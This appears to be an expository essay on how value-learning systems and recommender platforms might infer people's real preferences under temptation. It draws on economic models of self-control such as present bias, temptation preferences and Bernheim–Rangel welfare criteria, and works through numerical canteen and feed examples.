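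### Feeds that people can't put down

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts people see next, infer preferences from behaviour on a huge scale. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views mostly record fast, emotional reactions, so systems trained on them learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

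Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how inconsistent behaviour could mislead even a platform that only wants its users to be happy. In their model, a reflective self decides whether to open the app and enjoys each item until it has had enough. But each item may hook an impulsive self, which goes straight on to the next item whether or not the reflective self wants to stop. Suppose an item is worth 3 to the reflective self while it is still interested, and each item takes time worth 1.

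| Feed | Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self | Chance that the reflective self wants another | Average items watched | Average net gain to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| More worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 3 items to 5, but one of them more than doubles the user's gain and the other cuts it by two-thirds. A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell them apart. If it keeps making the feed harder to put down, sessions keep getting longer until the chance of being hooked reaches 0.8. Beyond that point the user would be worse off opening the app, so they quit.

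Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out which kind of feed it has. It can ask users how they feel after long sessions, check whether they visit less often as sessions get longer, or insert a break and see whether users leave. It can also count how many people switch on break reminders.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, use ratings instead. In their model, every item has a value u, which they call enrichment, and a temptation v. People choose by a weighted average of the two and rate by another that puts more weight on u, because rating something takes more thought than clicking on it. Suppose a documentary has a u of 10 and a v of 2, and a thriller a u of 6 and a v of 8. Someone who weights them equally when choosing watches the thriller, by 7 to 6. If the same person gives u three-quarters of the weight when rating,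 they rate the documentary higher, by 8 to 6.5. Given both sets of weights, a program could solve for u and v exactly. In simulations and on MovieLens, a set of real film ratings, their system did better than systems that took choices at face value or recommended only the most enriching items.

Ratings are much easier to collect than choices between menus. However, the split depends on assumed weights, and someone who feels guilty about enjoying a thriller may rate it too harshly.

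Neither model includes a cost of resisting. For Kleinberg and colleagues, someone who closes the app after a struggle is as well off as someone who closes it easily. They find that offering more options can do harm because each one might hook the impulsive self. If each thumbnail has a 20 per cent chance of hooking it, a screen of five has a 67 per cent chance. But thumbnails that hook no one are harmless. Anwar and colleagues likewise count only the u of what people end up watching, so a thriller shown beside a documentary does harm only if someone picks it. The best strategy in their model is to recommend one item at a time. This would also spare people the effort of refusing other items, but the model doesn't include that benefit.

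A platform could look for the effort of resisting suggested videos by offering a setting that hides them. In both models, people who expect suggestions to change what they watch should want the setting. People who find it a strain to refuse suggestions would want it even if they always watched exactly what they came for. If these people kept taking a minute to switch it on at the start of every visit, and their viewing didn't change, fear of lapsing would be a poor explanation unless they greatly overestimated the risk.

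## Which choices each model treats as a person's real preferences

People who turn on a setting that hides suggested videos are choosing what they will later choose from. Most economists who study self-control would take that choice seriously, but they disagree about how to interpret the video people then watch. Suppose a value learner sees that someone always orders an apple if they can order on Monday, but always takes a brownie if both desserts are in front of them on Tuesday. Each model implies a different interpretation of these choices.

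| Model | Choices that show what the person wants | What the brownie on Tuesday means | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook choice theory | All of them | Their tastes have changed since Monday | Nothing |
| Present bias | Those they make before any option is immediate | They underweighted the future | Persuading them, or removing the brownie |
| Planner-doer | The rules they set for themselves | Enough guilt to stop them would have cost too much | A rule that works without guilt |
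| Dual-self | The long-run self's, after subtracting the cost of control | Resisting would have cost more than it gained | Removing the brownie |
| Temptation preferences | Those between menus | A reasonable compromise, given the menu | Removing the brownie |

The planner's rules are easy to mistake for preferences. In Shefrin and Thaler's comparison, a bank owner may forbid an employee to lend to friends without believing that every friend is a bad risk. Someone who swears off brownies may likewise think one a month would be ideal but not trust themselves to stop there. A value learner that treated this rule as a preference would never suggest a brownie, even to someone who thinks one a month is ideal.

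In the dual-self model, the learner should count the enjoyment of a brownie in full and subtract the cost of control whenever it expects the person to resist. If it left the cost out, it would value an apple eaten beside a strongly tempting brownie at 10, even though the person gets only 5 from it.

In the temptation model, the learner should infer commitment utility, u, from choices between menus. Gul and Pesendorfer describe the later choice from a menu as the best compromise between what the person would have committed to and the cost of self-control. That choice is reliable evidence of what the person picks from that menu, but not of which menu the person wants.

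### Changing the advice or changing the menu

The models differ most on whether persuasion helps. Persuading someone to choose the apple while the brownie is on the counter, as in the dual-self example, makes them better off by 4 if they are present-biased with a beta of 0.4, but worse off by 1 if they have a self-control cost and the brownie's v is 5. Removing the brownie makes them better off by 4 in either case.

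A coaching app that reminds people of their goals at the counter and counts the apples they eat would record the same success for both kinds of user. If the app can't distinguish them, reminders raise average welfare as long as more than one user in five is present-biased.

That threshold rises with the strength of the temptation. If the brownie's v is 9, persuading someone with a self-control cost leaves them with 1 instead of 6, and more than five in nine users must be present-biased for the reminders to help on average. Under the temptation model, persuasion does the most harm to people with the strongest cravings, and a well-meaning coach would probably remind them most often.

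Some advice helps both kinds of people. Telling someone on Monday about a canteen without brownies does, and so does any true remark that makes the brownie less appealing, such as that it is a day old.

### Menus can be tempting too

Economists have traditionally defined welfare by choice, so that whatever a person chooses is better for them. This avoids having to judge what is good for other people. Gul and Pesendorfer's model applies this rule to a person's earlier choice of menu, because temptation may lead them to choose a dessert that isn't best for them.

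Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, objects that menu choices reveal real preferences only if people make them when nothing tempts them. A dieter may know that a vegetarian restaurant is the wiser choice and still feel drawn to one that serves burgers, because the thought of tonight's burger is already tempting. Noor sees a similar problem in addiction treatment. Drugs such as disulfiram, which makes people ill if they drink, have limited effect mainly because patients who say they want the treatment stop taking them.

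In his model, a menu is as tempting as the most tempting item on it, and this pull fades the further away the menu is in time. Suppose a brownie has a v of 5 and loses a tenth of its remaining pull for each day of delay. The canteen with only apples is worth 10. The canteen with both desserts is really worth 6, but when the person chooses between canteens, the brownie's remaining pull adds to that canteen's appeal.

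| When they choose a canteen | Remaining pull of the brownie | Appeal of the canteen with both | Choice | Apparent gain from removing the brownie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 4.5 | 10.5 | Both desserts | −0.5 |
| 3 days ahead | 3.6 | 9.6 | Apples only | 0.4 |
| 7 days ahead | 2.4 | 8.4 | Apples only | 1.6 |
| 30 days ahead | 0.2 | 6.2 | Apples only | 3.8 |

The true gain is 4 in every row. A learner that relied on the choice made one day ahead would conclude that the person is better off with the brownie available, and even from the choice made a week ahead it would infer less than half of the gain.

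Noor proposes observing how people choose between options as both are delayed further and further, and treating the ranking they settle into as their real preference. People often switch to the larger, later payment when both payments are pushed into the future. Noor interprets these reversals as evidence that delay makes temptation easier to resist. He shows that in his model the settled ranking matches the u that Gul and Pesendorfer would infer if people could choose menus without being tempted.

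It is unclear how far ahead people must choose for their choices to show their real preferences. Noor cites an experiment in which a reversal appeared only at a delay of almost three and a half years. The rewards were money, though, and people may doubt a promise of payment years away for reasons unrelated to temptation. He also points to a pension plan that let employees commit part of their future pay rises to saving, which between 27 and 78 per cent joined, depending on the firm. This suggests that those who joined did not trust themselves to decide just before the rise arrived, although Noor accepts that it proves little unless we know how soon a reward must be to count as immediate.

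Choosing food a week in advance probably doesn't always stop current hunger from affecting the choice. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Every option was a week away, so the beta-delta formula can't explain the difference.

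### Doubting one's own goals

Rationalization, as well as temptation, can distort a choice of menu. Kopylov and Noor (2016), in *Commitments and Weak Resolve*, describe a compulsive gambler choosing between the theatre and a casino. She thinks the theatre is better for her than heavy gambling, but tells herself that a little recreational gambling would be fine and that she can stop. She goes to the casino and gambles heavily. She chose the casino because she preferred the light gambling she expected there, so her choice of menu is a poor guide to what she wanted even at the time.

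In most models of commitment, someone who is certain to gamble heavily at the casino would never rank it above the theatre. Kopylov and Noor allow for this ranking by adding a stage between the calm moment when people make plans and the moment of temptation. In this stage, people begin to doubt their goals.

This means that a person can break a commitment and still be better off for having made it. In one of their examples, a full workout is worth 30, light exercise 20 and an evening on the couch 0. The person can stay at home, where they would end up on the couch, or go to the gym, where they would exercise lightly. Without a pledge they stay at home, partly because they tell themselves that they could exercise there. Suppose they pledge to forfeit 15 unless they do the full workout. The penalty also applies to exercising at home, so that excuse loses its appeal and they go to the gym. They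 exercise lightly, break the pledge and end with 5, compared with 0 if they had stayed at home without a pledge.

A learner that saw only the forfeit might infer that the pledge was a mistake, or that the person doesn't value exercise. Taken literally, the pledge is also misleading about their aims, since they never expected to do the full workout. Kopylov and Noor make a similar point about giving something up completely. Someone may think one cigarette with their morning coffee is better than none and still do best to swear off smoking, because the thought of that one cigarette persuades them to keep a pack in the house.

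Some commitments that people fail to keep may therefore have worked as intended. But most of the evidence on broken commitments also fits simpler explanations, such as people overestimating their willpower. The example depends on particular numbers, so it shows that a commitment can be sensible even if it is later broken, but not that this is common.

### Monday's judgment against Tuesday's

Present bias raises the question of which choices to trust most plainly, because the long-run criterion favours the choices people make in advance over those they make when tempted. The usual defence is that people judge better at a distance from temptation. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, point out that one could equally argue that people appreciate a pleasure properly only in the moment, and think about it too abstractly beforehand. They argue that choices alone cannot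 settle which view is right.

In the canteen example, suppose a person without present bias expects on Monday to get 4 units of enjoyment from eating the brownie, but actually gets 9. With the 2 units that come later, the brownie is worth 11 and the apple 10. The person orders the apple on Monday and takes the brownie on Tuesday, as someone with a beta of 0.4 would. Removing the brownie would lower their welfare by 1, but the long-run criterion would count it as a gain of 4, because it uses Monday's estimate that the brownie is worth 6.

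Over time, though, the two explanations should lead to different choices. Someone who keeps finding brownies better than expected should start ordering them on Mondays, while a present-biased person should go on ordering apples. The long-run criterion is therefore easier to defend for familiar temptations than for new ones. The main alternative, which accepts a change only if it makes no self worse off, also has an odd consequence. As Bernheim and Rangel note, economists usually assume that each self cares only about the present and the future. If so, saving everything for the last day of one's life is optimal even for someone with no present bias, because any other plan leaves the last day's self worse off.

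Bernheim and Rangel propose respecting a person's choices where those choices agree and accepting that welfare is ambiguous where they conflict. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. Someone with a beta of 0.4 chooses the apple on Monday and the brownie on Tuesday, so neither counts as better. Removing the brownie or persuading the person to refuse it therefore doesn't count as an improvement. Someone with a beta of 0.7 chooses the apple on both days, so the apple counts as better.

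The test covers every way of arranging the choice, which makes it stricter than it looks. Suppose someone with a beta of 0.55 picks the apple over the brownie on both days. They can now either order the brownie on Monday, or wait until Tuesday and choose between the apple and a doughnut that gives 5.6 now and nothing later. On Tuesday they would take the doughnut, because the apple would be worth only 5.5 to them. Foreseeing this, they order the brownie on Monday, even though waiting would have let them choose the apple. The apple is therefore no longer the unambiguous winner. Under Bernheim and Rangel's formula, the apple wins unambiguously over the brownie only if beta is above 0.6.

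Their criterion also quickly becomes less decisive as delays lengthen. If each period is a day, beta is 0.95 and delta is close to 1, a payoff 30 days away counts for only about a fifth of its value in the test of whether the option that provides it is clearly better. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the criterion may settle questions about short delays but not about saving for retirement. Infante and colleagues call the basic criterion "rather unhelpful" because it leaves so much undecided.

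Bernheim and Rangel's approach also has trouble accounting for the strain of resisting temptation. It treats choosing a canteen and then a dessert as a single choice of dessert made in two steps. Under this treatment, someone who pays a dollar to eat where there are no brownies, and would have eaten an apple in either place, has chosen the more expensive of two identical apples. To recognise the strain, an analyst has to treat an apple eaten beside a brownie as a different option from an apple eaten alone, as Gul and Pesendorfer do. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts decide whether to make this distinction, but they suggest that a feature belongs to an option only if it would stay the same when somebody else did the choosing. The strain of refusing a brownie fails that test because it disappears when someone else chooses.

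Analysts can rank more pairs of options with the criterion if they discard some choices, such as those people make when they can't pay attention or can't carry out what they intend. Bernheim and Rangel show that discarding such choices can support the long-run criterion. The dispute is then over which choices analysts should discard.

### Is there a real self to find?

Infante and colleagues see discarding suspect choices as part of a wider habit they call preference purification. Many behavioural economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues think these economists picture a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons or why its preferences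 should be consistent.

"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes a man called Joe, who is more likely to take cream cake in a cafeteria when it is displayed prominently. It then describes SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The cake's position might still affect SuperReasoner, because he still has to notice the cake and feel like eating it. Perfect self-control would let a person do what they judge best, but it wouldn't show which preference is real when their judgment about eating a brownie differs between Monday and Tuesday.

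Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Households often fail to pick the cheapest electricity tariff, even though the electricity is the same from every supplier. Prices give an independent standard for calling this an error, but there is no such standard for choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar. On this view, a program that removes the brownie from a present-biased person who wants it at the counter is closer to overriding that person's preference than to correcting a mistake.

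Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replies that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Beck distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can then ask what a person's preferences would be if they were coherent, without supposing that some part of the person already holds them. But coherence alone doesn't determine those preferences here, because wanting the apple on both days and wanting the brownie on both days are both coherent.

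The objection has less force against Gul and Pesendorfer's model, because the person's preferences are the same on Monday and Tuesday and an observer doesn't have to choose between two selves. An experimenter could test whether real people's preferences are this stable by offering to take the brownie away while someone is standing in front of it. The burger experiment is the closest anyone has come to this test, but its results have other possible explanations.

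### What an unsure learner should do

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) proposes that some AI systems should have a duty to the people they serve, like the one lawyers and doctors have. In its procedure, a designer assesses those people's best interests before making the system loyal to them. For someone with a self-control problem, that assessment depends on which model of self-control is right, and a system learning the person's preferences will often have to act without knowing.

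Suppose the canteen's program records only that a customer buys a brownie every day. The customer may be present-biased with a beta of 0.4, have a self-control cost with a v of 5, or just be fond of brownies. Removing the brownie leaves the customer 4 better off in the first two cases and 4 worse off in the third. Persuasion leaves a present-biased customer 4 better off and a customer with a self-control cost 1 worse off, while a customer who is just fond of brownies ignores it. These figures leave out any value people place on resisting.

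| Chance of present bias | Chance of a self-control cost | Chance of simple fondness | Remove | Persuade | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | **3.2** | 2.1 | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.6 | **2.3** | 0 |
| 5% | 35% | 60% | −0.8 | −0.15 | **0** |

Present bias is equally likely in the top two rows, but the best action differs. Removal is better than persuasion when the chance of a self-control cost is more than four-fifths of the chance that the customer just likes brownies. A program that considered only present bias and fondness for brownies would have no reason to choose removal over persuasion, because persuasion would do as much good and no harm.

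The program can do better by offering in advance, for free, to keep brownies away from customers, and using persuasion at the counter only on those who decline. People with a self-control cost should accept, even if they underestimate how tempting the brownie will be, and so should sophisticated present-biased people. Those who decline are either naive present-biased people, for whom persuasion gains 4, or people fond of brownies, who will ignore it. The expected gains in the three rows rise to 3.6, 2.8 and 1.6, more than any single action achieves. Some customers will accept by mistake, as people did with the gym contracts, but if one brownie-lover in ten did, the average loss would be at most about 0.24.

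The plan fails if Noor is right and the program makes its offer too late. In his model, a customer with a v of 5 may turn down the offer the day before because the canteen with brownies already tempts them. The program would then treat them as naive and persuade them at the counter, which makes them worse off. If every customer with a self-control cost declined, the gain in the top row would fall from 3.6 to 2.1, which is no better than persuading everyone and well below the gain from removing the brownie.

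Making the offer both a month ahead and a day ahead would reveal the error. A customer tempted by the menu itself should accept the early offer and decline the late one, while a customer who likes brownies, or who naively expects to resist them, should decline both. The program should therefore try to persuade only people who decline the early offer, and disregard refusals made the day before.
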